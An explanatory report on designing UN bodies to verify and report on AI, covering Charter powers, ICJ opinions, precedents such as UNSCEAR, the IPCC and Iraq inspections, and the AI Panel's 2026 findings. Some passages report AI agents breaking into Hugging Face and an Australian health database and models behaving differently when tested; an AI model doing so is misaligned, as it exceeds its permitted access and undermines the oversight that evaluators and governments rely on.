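# Design of UN-created bodies for verifying and reporting on AI systems

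## What a UN body on AI is, and which ones exist

A United Nations (UN) body for verifying and reporting on artificial intelligence (AI) systems would collect information from the states and companies that build them, check it against independent evidence and publish the results. No such body exists, but the UN has two smaller institutions devoted to AI, both founded in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the AI Panel) consists of 40 experts who write a yearly report on the state of the research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, scientists and campaigners discuss policy. The powers of both institutions depend largely on how they were legally created.

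### The UN's organs and the ways to found a body

The General Assembly consists of all 193 UN member states, each with one vote. It controls the UN's budget and may set up bodies to help with its work, but for states, its resolutions are generally only recommendations.

The Security Council is much smaller, with 15 members, and on paper much stronger, because its decisions on international peace and security bind every UN member state. Five members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each of them can veto a decision.

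The Secretariat is the UN's staff, headed by the Secretary-General (António Guterres until the end of December 2026). The Secretary-General carries out what the Assembly and the Council decide and can press governments in public, but cannot legislate.

The specialised agencies are organisations separate from the UN, with their own founding treaties, members and budgets. Two of them matter for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) writes technical standards for communications networks, and UNESCO is the agency for education, science and culture. Both help to run the Global Dialogue's secretariat, and Guterres thanked them for this in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

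The quickest way to create an international body is through a UN General Assembly resolution, because the body exists as soon as the Assembly adopts the text. The Assembly created the AI Panel this way, through *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325.

The Security Council can go further and require a state to accept inspections. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it created the UN Special Commission to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and oversee their destruction, and it obliged Iraq to let the inspectors in.

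The remaining route is a treaty, which states negotiate and sign, and which binds only those that ratify it. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose founding treaty took effect in 1957. Its inspectors can check a state's accounts of its nuclear material because the state has signed an agreement admitting them.

The concentration of computing power in two countries makes the choice among these routes harder for AI. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to AI Panel figures in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto an AI inspectorate of the kind the Council imposed on Iraq. A treaty that neither ratified would leave out 90 percent of that computing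 power. A General Assembly resolution can pass without their consent, but for that reason it gives nobody the right to enter a data centre in either country.

### Frontier AI and dual-use technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry. A model can leave the frontier without changing, because somebody releases a better one, so a mandate that names particular systems or specifies a fixed model size will soon be out of date.

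Dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both harmless and harmful ones. The classic example is a uranium enrichment plant, which can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. With AI, the concern extends to knowledge. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain, and argued that the Council should therefore take up the subject.

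The UN's existing arrangements are poorly suited to dual-use AI because the Assembly limited both the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain. Guterres, opening the first Global Dialogue, conceded that AI "does not respect that line", because the same models and chips are already used on the battlefield. A verifying body under the same limit could perhaps count the chips in a data centre, but would have to stop its inquiries once it found that their use was military.

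### Four functions, and one training run

People who call for "oversight" of AI often mean quite different activities. Four of these need to be distinguished from one another, namely scientific assessment, reporting, verification and standard-setting.

Suppose that a company trains a new frontier model on 100,000 specialised chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 arithmetic operations per second at best, and the company manages to use 40 percent of that capacity. The total number of operations, called the training compute and measured in FLOP, is the number of chips times the speed of each, times the share in use, times the number of seconds:

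100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

**Scientific assessment** would produce a chapter in a report. Its writers would read the published tests of this model and similar ones, then describe what the evidence supports, such as how well these models find software flaws and where researchers disagree about that. The chapter might not mention this particular run. Assessors rely on what others choose to publish, so they have very little to assess if a company publishes nothing.

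Under **reporting**, the company, or the government of the country where it works, would send an international body a declaration. It would state that the company used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, where and when it did so, and which safety tests it ran, with their results. If the model later broke out of its test environment, an incident report would follow. The body could compare declarations, publish them and notice who had sent none, but it would not know whether the compute figure was right.

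**Verification** would produce a finding about that number by checking the declaration against evidence that the company does not control alone, such as a chip maker's sales records, the site's electricity use, or a count of the machines on the floor. A count of 200,000 chips would not prove the declaration false, since the other half may have been serving customers, but the use of that half would need an explanation. Verification can be routine, as with regular inspections, or it can begin with a suspicion, in which case it is usually called an investigation. In either case, the finding may well be that the evidence does not settle the matter.

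**Standard-setting** would produce a document that everybody else uses. It would define how to count training compute, including whether the figure of 3 × 10^26 covers a first attempt that the company abandoned after three weeks, later rounds of fine-tuning, or the work of an older model that wrote part of the training text. Without shared counting rules, two honest companies could do identical work and declare different totals, and an inspector could not call either of them wrong. The standard could also specify which tests a developer should run before release and what result is good enough.

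The four depend on one another, which is perhaps why speeches don't clearly distinguish them. At the first Global Dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposed that states work on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, compatible incident reporting and multilingual evaluation methods before the 2027 meeting. It also wanted a world in which "safety claims can be verified". Nearly all of the proposed work concerns standards or reporting channels, and states could agree on all of it without giving anyone the job of verifying safety claims.

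### From the Global Digital Compact to the first Global Dialogue

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, speaking to Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, traces discussion of AI at the UN to 2013, when a human rights expert reporting to the UN's Human Rights Council raised the issue of autonomous weapons. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) dates the civilian track of that discussion from October 2023, when Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In September 2024 that body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue.

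Member states took up both ideas that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims for digital technology, including AI. The Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader resolution, the Pact for the Future. A year later, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, Guterres called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". "Universal" is fair, but "agreement" slightly overstates the status of an annex to an Assembly resolution, which creates political commitments but no legal duties for states.

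The Assembly carried out both commitments on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. In February 2026 it appointed the AI Panel's members, a step that Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes as the launch of the first global scientific body for assessing AI's impact. Only a few months later, on 1 July 2026, the AI Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, joined Guterres in New York to release a preliminary report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

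The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has told its co-chairs to hold consultations among governments and look for "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, a task the first co-chairs did not have. Their results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which is permanent yet, continue on their present terms.

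### What the existing bodies leave undone

No UN body currently verifies anything about AI systems. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the AI Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and resolution 79/325 tasks it with synthesising existing research. The resolution gives the AI Panel no right to demand documents from a company or to visit one. The Global Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and ends with a summary by its co-chairs.

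Scientific assessment is the best served of the four functions, and the AI Panel is not the only group doing it. Bengio also chairs a separate expert review that governments began at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England. Its *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) each named an adviser for the report. It is not a UN document, though it is easy to confuse with the AI Panel's report.

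The UN already has some role in setting standards. The ITU has long written technical standards, and UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Neither agency's work has produced an accepted way to test a frontier model, and in Geneva, Guterres still listed "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" among the things the world needs. The 2023 advisory body also proposed a Standards Exchange to make technical rules compatible, but resolution 79/325 did not create one.

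Resolution 79/325 creates no channel for states or companies to report large training runs or AI incidents to the UN. Fudan University's commentary on the preliminary report lists unified incident reporting and independent third-party assessment among the issues that need early attention.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Researchers had long described the conditions under which people might lose control of an AI system. Bengio said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all of them had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The statement came out on 21 September, as heads of government were gathering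 in New York. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, and the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the Assembly that month, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. (The Center on International Cooperation gives 128 for 2026.) Most of those countries had no means of judging the systems they were worried about. The Panel had already written in its preliminary report that the institutions needed for independent assessment of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on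 AI wants governments to act*).

Guterres addressed this gap at a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, where he called on member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants it within a year. According to allAfrica, he wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, which are a matter of standards, basic transparency requirements, which are a form of reporting, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". The last would amount to verification, provided that evaluators can access the models without depending on the developer's goodwill. Before the summit, Gill described the aim as safeguards that are "independently verifiable", but added that this did not mean uniform global regulation. Neither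 named a body to do the verifying.

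## What the General Assembly can create and order without a treaty

The General Assembly could create an AI verification office at any of its sessions as a subsidiary organ, a body that helps the Assembly do its own work. The office could receive declarations, employ inspectors and publish what they find, but it would need the host state's consent to enter a data centre. Both the power and its limit come from the UN Charter and from how judges have since interpreted it.

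### What the Charter allows

Article 10 of the United Nations Charter allows the General Assembly to discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to states, the Security Council or both. Article 13 requires it to "initiate studies" to promote cooperation in political, economic, social and several other fields, a mandate that easily covers the AI Panel's yearly report.

Article 11 extends these powers to peace and security, including disarmament and the regulation of armaments. The restriction of the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI is therefore the Assembly's own choice, and a later resolution could drop it. But Article 11 also obliges the Assembly to refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security that requires "action". If "action" included sending out inspectors, the Assembly could not create an inspection office.

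Article 12 also bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them. The Council's meeting on AI in September 2026 probably does not fall under this rule, because a general debate about AI safety is neither a dispute nor a particular situation. A cyberattack by one country's AI agents on another country would be a harder case. The Assembly has often adopted resolutions on conflicts that the Council was also handling. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted that practice in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory.

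Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The only exception is the Security Council's enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace. A government could invoke Article 2(7) against international rules on how its companies test their models. It would have a weaker case after an event like the OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government database, since harm in another country is hard to describe as a domestic matter. Compulsory inspection would plainly count as intervention, but a voluntary register of training runs hardly would.

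No state has a veto in the Assembly. Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, which include budgetary questions and recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority for most others. Only votes for and against count, so if 43 states abstained, a vote of 100 to 50 would meet the two-thirds requirement. Supporters of an AI office might present it as technical cooperation and create it by a simple majority, but they would still need two-thirds to fund it from the UN budget.

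The Assembly's strongest power over states is financial. Under Article 17, it approves the UN budget and divides the cost among the members, who must pay. A state would owe its share of the office's cost even if it had voted against creating it. Under Article 19, a state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

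Article 22 allows the Assembly to found the office itself, as one of "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary for the performance of its functions". The article does not list what such an organ may do, so the Court has had to set the limits.

### Three opinions of the International Court of Justice

Between 1948 and 1961 the Assembly asked the Court three questions whose answers outline most of what a new UN body could do. The answers are advisory opinions, which are not binding but carry great weight as interpretations of the Charter.

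The first request followed a series of attacks on people working for the UN. The Assembly asked whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury, both for its own losses and for the victim's. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice answered yes, unanimously on the UN's own losses and by 11 votes to 4 on the victim's. The Charter does not mention such a power, but the Court reasoned that the UN has implied powers, which are those it needs to perform its duties. The Court found that the UN needed this one because it had to send people into dangerous places, and they could not work independently if they relied on their own governments for protection.

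The UN could therefore bring a claim in its own name if police in some country beat up an inspector from an AI office, even if the inspector was a citizen of that country. The International Court of Justice also held in its opinion that the UN is a legal person separate from its members and can deal with states in its own right. The Court added that the UN is "certainly not a super-state". A state would still have to consent before the UN could take it to a tribunal.

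The second opinion concerned the UN's staff. In 1949 the Assembly had created an Administrative Tribunal to hear employees' complaints about their contracts. By 1953 the Tribunal had awarded compensation in 11 cases. The Secretary-General needed another $179,420 to pay the awards, and some governments did not want to pay. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse. In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the Court said by nine votes to three that it could not.

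The International Court of Justice again had to find an implied power, because the Charter does not mention a staff court. The UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts, so without a tribunal its employees would have had no judge to turn to. The objecting governments accepted that the Assembly could create a tribunal, but argued that a subordinate body could not bind its creator or limit the Assembly's express power over the budget. The Court replied that national parliaments regularly create courts whose judgments bind them, and that approving a budget includes honouring debts the organisation already owes. The Assembly remained free to abolish the Tribunal or to provide for review of its future judgments.

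The Assembly could thus give an AI office real independence by promising that no government would edit its findings and by copying the rule that the Assembly could dismiss a Tribunal member only if all the other Tribunal members agreed that the person was unsuitable. The Tribunal's judgments bound the UN because they settled disputes between the UN and its own employees. But an AI office would judge the conduct of outsiders, and nothing in the 1954 opinion would make its findings binding on them.

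The third opinion, *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), is the most important for inspection. In 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, the Assembly created the UN Emergency Force to supervise the ceasefire. A larger operation in the Congo followed in 1960, on the Council's initiative. Several states objected to the bills and argued that only the Council could deal with such matters. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which members have to share. The Court answered yes, by nine votes to five.

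In the opinion, the judges read "action" in Article 11 narrowly, as coercive action, which only the Council can order. They found that the Assembly may organise operations with the consent of the states concerned. They described its powers as "not merely hortatory" and listed investigation, observation and supervision among the tasks it may give to subsidiary organs. They also established a presumption that the UN has acted within its powers whenever a measure is appropriate for one of its stated purposes. A government challenging the legality of an AI office would therefore start from a weak position.

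In the same passage, however, the International Court of Justice said that the Assembly's use of such organs "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned". The Secretary-General had already taken this view in 1956, when he told the Assembly that it could not station the force in any country without that government's agreement.

The Court's doctrine of implied powers does not give an AI office a right to enter states without their consent. Implied powers have to serve duties that the Charter already gives to the UN, and the Charter gives the Assembly no duty to inspect states against their will. Supporters of a strong office might argue that it must have an implied right of entry because verification is worth little without access. But the Assembly cannot create a duty to inspect by writing it into the office's mandate and then treat entry as essential to performing it.

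Even the power to charge members has proved weaker in practice than in law. According to a United Nations record, a delegate in the Assembly's budget committee still said after the 1962 opinion that the financing of the two operations violated the Charter. The Soviet Union kept withholding its share, and the Assembly never took away its vote.

### An illustrative resolution, clause by clause

The clauses below are invented, but most of their verbs come from the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325.

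| Clause of the resolution | Who must act | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *Establishes* an AI Verification Office within the UN to receive declarations of large training runs and check them | The UN | A state can ignore the office or seek a majority to abolish it, but cannot prevent its work by staying away |
| 2. *Requests* the Secretary-General to appoint a director and 60 staff | The Secretary-General | The Assembly can protest and demand explanations, though no court will enforce the request |
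| 3. *Requires* all staff to disclose their financial interests in AI companies | Anyone who wants to work there | The person does not get the job, or loses it |
| 4. *Decides* to give the office $20 million from the UN budget for its first year | Every member state, which owes its share | The state runs up arrears and may eventually lose its vote |
| 5. *Invites* states to declare training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to admit inspectors | Nobody | The office can report that a state sent no declaration or refused a visit |
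| 6. *Encourages* companies to open their training records to the office | Nobody | The office can report that a company declined |
| 7. *Decides* that every state shall admit inspectors within 30 days | Nobody, despite the verb | The state has broken no legal duty, and the office can only report the refusal |

The tone of a verb in a General Assembly resolution is a poor guide to its force. When the Assembly "requests" that the Secretary-General carry out a task, Article 98 of the Charter obliges him to do it. In resolution 79/325, "requires" applies only to candidates for the AI Panel, who must disclose conflicts of interest. The Assembly can set this condition because it controls who sits on the Panel. It has no similar control over a company that trains models in California or Hangzhou.

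A resolution would use the word "encourages" for donors, companies and specialised agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. Article 17 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly examine the agencies' administrative budgets, but only to make recommendations. If the resolution's drafters wanted the ITU to define how to count training compute, they would have to persuade its members separately.

Campaigners for inspection would most like to see clause 7, but even the best legal argument for it is unconvincing. That argument starts from Article 2(5), under which members must give the UN "every assistance" in any action it takes in accordance with the Charter. The International Court of Justice stressed the importance of that duty in 1949. If founding the office is lawful UN action, the argument runs, then states must assist it, and assistance includes admitting inspectors. But this reasoning would turn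 almost any recommendation into an order as soon as the Assembly created a body to pursue it. It also conflicts with the Court's later statement about consent. Article 2(5) more plausibly obliges a state to protect inspectors whom it has already let in.

Suppose the Assembly adopts clauses 1 to 6, the company in the earlier example completes its training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and its government sends no declaration. The office may still study satellite images, chip sales and the company's publications, and accept information from other governments or former employees. The Assembly has already founded a body that works from outside like this, the 2016 mechanism that collects evidence of crimes in Syria. The AI office could then publish an estimate of the run's size. It could not fine the company or stop the run, and it would have no legal ground for accusing the government of a breach.

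### Ways to add obligation afterwards

A state can bind itself by declaring publicly that it will accept inspections. The Court held in 1974 that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Assembly could attach a model declaration to its resolution, and the office could keep a public list of the states that had made one. But each state would write its own terms. One government might admit inspectors to any data centre at a week's notice, while another might exclude every site with a military customer and reserve the right to withdraw at any time. The states with the most to hide would presumably not make a declaration.

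An agreement between the UN and a host state can be more precise. It might specify which buildings inspectors may enter, what equipment they may bring, how they protect trade secrets and what immunity they have from arrest. This would legally be a treaty, but it needs only two parties, so the office could begin work in one willing country without waiting for the others. However, the host state may later withdraw its consent. The UN Emergency Force operated in Egypt with Egyptian permission for more than ten years, but in May 1967 Egypt asked it to leave, the Secretary-General withdrew it, and war broke out the following month.

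The office might also sign contracts with companies, which hold most of the evidence it would need. A developer could agree to preserve its training logs, give evaluators access to a model before release and report serious incidents within a few days. Because the UN has immunity in national courts, the contract would need to provide some form of arbitration for disputes. A more serious problem is that national laws on export controls or military secrets could prevent the company from handing over information it had promised. The contract also would not bind competitors that had not signed one.

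Endorsement by the Security Council would be the quickest way to bind all states, though its effect would depend heavily on the wording. If the Council merely welcomed the office's work, states would have no new duties. Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and it could ask the office to help after an AI incident. To compel a state to admit inspectors, the Council would normally first find a threat to the peace and then adopt a binding decision under Chapter VII. Article 27 requires nine votes and no veto for such a decision. The United States and China could therefore veto inspections of themselves while voting to impose them on other countries, which would probably resent this.

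Finally, states could negotiate a treaty after the office has started work and make its voluntary procedures binding, much as agreements with the IAEA oblige states to accept nuclear inspections. Several years of trial visits would give negotiators evidence of which measurements work. But major states could still decline to join, and a voluntary office could even delay the treaty if governments cited it as proof that they had already dealt with the problem.

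### What the Security Council could order in Iraq

The inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War show how much more the UN Security Council can demand. The Council adopted *Resolution 687*, the legal basis for the inspections, under Chapter VII on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The resolution required Iraq to "unconditionally accept" the destruction of the banned weapons and gave it 15 days to declare what it held and where. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) could visit the declared sites and any others the Commission chose.

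The power to choose sites matters because a dishonest state will leave its most revealing buildings out of its declaration. The Council also put economic pressure on Iraq by barring other states from resuming normal imports of Iraqi goods, including oil, until the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. An AI office created by the Assembly would have neither the right to choose sites nor economic pressure to back its demands.

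Iraq accepted the resolution within three days, and on 18 April it declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but no biological weapons programme, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. It admitted in 1995 that it had run one. Although the resolution was binding, the UN still negotiated an exchange of letters with Iraq on the inspectors' rights and immunities, which took effect on 14 May. In late June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium. The inspectors later secured the equipment and supervised its destruction.

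The obstruction continued for years. In *Resolution 1060* (1996), the UN Security Council called Iraq's exclusion of inspectors from sites they had chosen a "clear violation" and insisted on unrestricted access. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, a collection of Council resolutions, includes two more from 1997 that condemned Iraq for repeatedly refusing access. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but Iraq did not let the new inspectors in until November 2002, under the threat of an American-led invasion. They left in March 2003, shortly before the invasion began.

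Binding authority did make a difference in Iraq. It allowed the Security Council to treat each refusal of access as a breach and to keep the embargo in place, and the inspectors found and destroyed many banned weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and none of the five permanent members vetoed the demands on it. Neither the United States nor China has just lost a war, and both can veto Council demands on themselves.

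## How a scientific panel turns research into an agreed assessment

Scientific assessment is the easiest function to give a UN body on AI by General Assembly resolution, because scientists can review research without entering data centres. Whether governments believe the assessment depends largely on what evidence the panel admits, who checks the draft, and who must agree to it before publication. The UN has tried several assessment procedures since 1955.

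### Radiation data from governments

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. The next year the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) through resolution 913 (X). Its members are states, 15 at first and 31 today, and each sends a scientist with a team of advisers.

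The resolution asked governments for measurements of radioactivity in the environment and for research on how radiation affects people and their surroundings. UNSCEAR had to judge how useful each submission was and combine them into a summary by July 1958. It also had to recommend common methods for taking samples and counting radiation, because measurements of radioactive strontium in Swedish and Indian milk can't be compared if the two laboratories use different methods. It had no power to set exposure limits or rule on nuclear tests.

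Yasuhito Sasaki, a later chairman of UNSCEAR, told UNIS Vienna, the UN's information service in Austria, that governments were at first "very hesitant to talk about radiation". They still submitted many reports, and UNSCEAR's *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) takes up 22 pages of the first summary.

Today a small secretariat in Vienna collects national data and published studies, which specialists use to write drafts. The national delegations review the drafts at a yearly session and send them back for revision until they agree. The report then goes to the General Assembly with annexes of data. The IAEA and others use it to develop safety standards.

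According to UNIS Vienna, UNSCEAR's reports of 1958 and 1962 "laid the scientific grounds" for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The IAEA makes the same claim in almost the same words, so the two accounts hardly count as independent evidence. UNIS Vienna was also writing for UNSCEAR's fiftieth anniversary, so it had little reason to question the reports' influence.

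The dates only partly support the claim that UNSCEAR's reports led to the test ban treaty. A United Nations history of disarmament traces proposals for a separate test ban to 1954, two years before UNSCEAR first met. In 1961, three years after the first report, the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing, and the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. The treaty's preamble expresses a wish to end radioactive contamination, but concern about fallout does not fully explain the treaty's terms. It leaves out underground tests mainly because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect them. Some historians have argued that UNSCEAR helped to delay a test ban by treating a political demand as a subject for further study. The reports probably made it harder for any government to call fallout harmless, but there is little evidence that they caused the treaty.

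UNSCEAR also had to decide how close a scientific body could come to giving advice. In 1958 the Soviet delegation wanted the report to call for an immediate end to testing, but the majority refused. The agreed text stated that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health, and left governments to conclude for themselves that testing should end.

### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

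The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988 by the UN's weather and environment agencies, gives governments much more control over the wording. Its authors write a first draft from existing research. Outside experts comment on that draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors had to address more than 78,000 comments.

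Government delegates then meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists read. They go through it line by line, and each line needs consensus. The authors attend and can resist any change that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

This procedure makes it hard for governments to disown the text, because they have approved it. In 2021 even the big oil exporters accepted that humans had "unequivocally" warmed the planet. But the procedure also lets any delegation hold up a sentence it dislikes. In 2014, delegates removed several figures that sorted emissions by countries' income from a summary on cutting emissions, because they might have affected who would have to cut most. The data stayed in the chapters, where far fewer people saw them.

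A full cycle of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. If an AI panel followed the same procedure, the models it described would be obsolete by the time its reports were finished. The United States and China would also have to agree on every sentence about their own companies.

### A panel that can commission research

The UN General Assembly set up a Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War eight months before it created the AI Panel. *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), resolution 79/238, provides for 21 unpaid members who meet online at least quarterly. They are to update a UN study from 1989 and examine what a nuclear war would do to climate, health, farming and the economy over days, weeks and decades. The Assembly will consider their final report in 2027.

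The resolution requires scientific peer review and wide consultation, including with affected communities. It lets the panel's members "review and commission relevant studies, including modelling where appropriate". For example, if existing climate models give different estimates of how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, the panel can ask a research group to run the missing cases. The resolution also asks the IAEA and other agencies to contribute data and commissioned studies.

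France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the proposal in committee. Their defeat shows that the Assembly can order a scientific study of a military subject over the objections of nuclear powers.

### What the Assembly asked of the AI Panel

The AI Panel's mandate is narrower. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked it to synthesise and analyse "existing research" and to produce one yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution does not let the panel commission studies or run tests. The panel may add thematic briefs as it sees fit, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs present the yearly report at the Global Dialogue and answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not require outside review, and candidates only had to promise to take part personally in drafting and reviewing.

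In practice, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" means that the AI Panel can report that developers set their own danger thresholds without external verification, but cannot recommend that someone else set them. At the launch of the preliminary report in July 2026, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it did not recommend an international body to analyse models before release. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the AI Panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

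The preliminary report still comes close to giving advice in places. It describes sustained dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists as critical, and a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it.

The members took office in February and wrote the report in about a month and a half, using data up to May. They could work this quickly because no government had to approve the text. Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the result was "the minimum we all agree on". In the report's disclaimer, the panel more cautiously describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Readers cannot tell from the disclaimer which findings were disputed or by how many members.

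The report cites more than 380 works, including journal articles, statistics from international organisations, preprints not yet peer-reviewed, and documents from AI companies. Its treatment of jobs shows how the members handled conflicting results. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while a Danish study found effects near zero. The members included both and concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This is reasonable, but the results may also differ because the studies measured different things.

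### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Without the kind of independent assessment that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

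The tests are also becoming less useful. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months, and on other tests the best models now score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. Some models may have memorised the answers during training, and some can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The report adds that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, because testing the model alone can miss how an AI agent uses those tools and interacts with people.

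The report also lists seven areas in which the members could not yet draw confident conclusions. They do not know whether faster work on single tasks will lead to growth across economies, or how AI will affect overall employment. There is no standard way to measure AI's environmental impact over its whole life cycle. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but the size of the danger is poorly understood. The other gaps concern the AI supply chain, the effects on individuals and societies, and the effectiveness of governance.

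This last gap matters most for anyone designing a new UN body. The members found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary commitments. Most apply at the corporate level, and few include any measure of their real-world effect. Some have no measuring tools, while others count only inputs such as money spent. An international verification office would be another governance instrument, and its founders would have little evidence that the existing ones work. However, they could require the office to measure its own results from the start, for example by recording how often its checks changed a declared figure.

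At the report's launch, Guterres said "we can no longer say we did not know". Gill went further and called the realities the report described "independently verified", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. But the AI Panel had only read and compared what others had published, and Gill's wording could lead governments to think that somebody is already inspecting AI systems.

### The military exclusion

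The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats its limit to the non-military domain as binding, although the limit appears in the resolution's preamble rather than in its numbered decisions. The Panel's preliminary report does not cover military applications or autonomous weapons. The members also concluded that malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside their mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

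A future chapter on AI and pathogens could therefore discuss a terrorist group that asks a chatbot for help, but not an army laboratory that asks it the same questions, even though the technical evidence would be nearly identical. The members' reading is probably right, given that the Assembly excluded AI "for military purposes", but it leaves the UN without an assessment of how AI might help states build biological weapons.

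UNSCEAR assesses radiation from both military and peaceful sources, whereas the AI Panel leaves out military AI. The strontium in a milk sample is the same whatever the purpose of the explosion that produced it, and a committee that had to exclude fallout from weapons would have been of little use in 1958. Some governments, however, may have accepted the AI Panel only because it leaves out military uses.

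### The September brief

A yearly report suits a field whose facts change slowly, but some AI capabilities are changing quickly. According to the preliminary report, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of between 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8 in the 12 months between reports.

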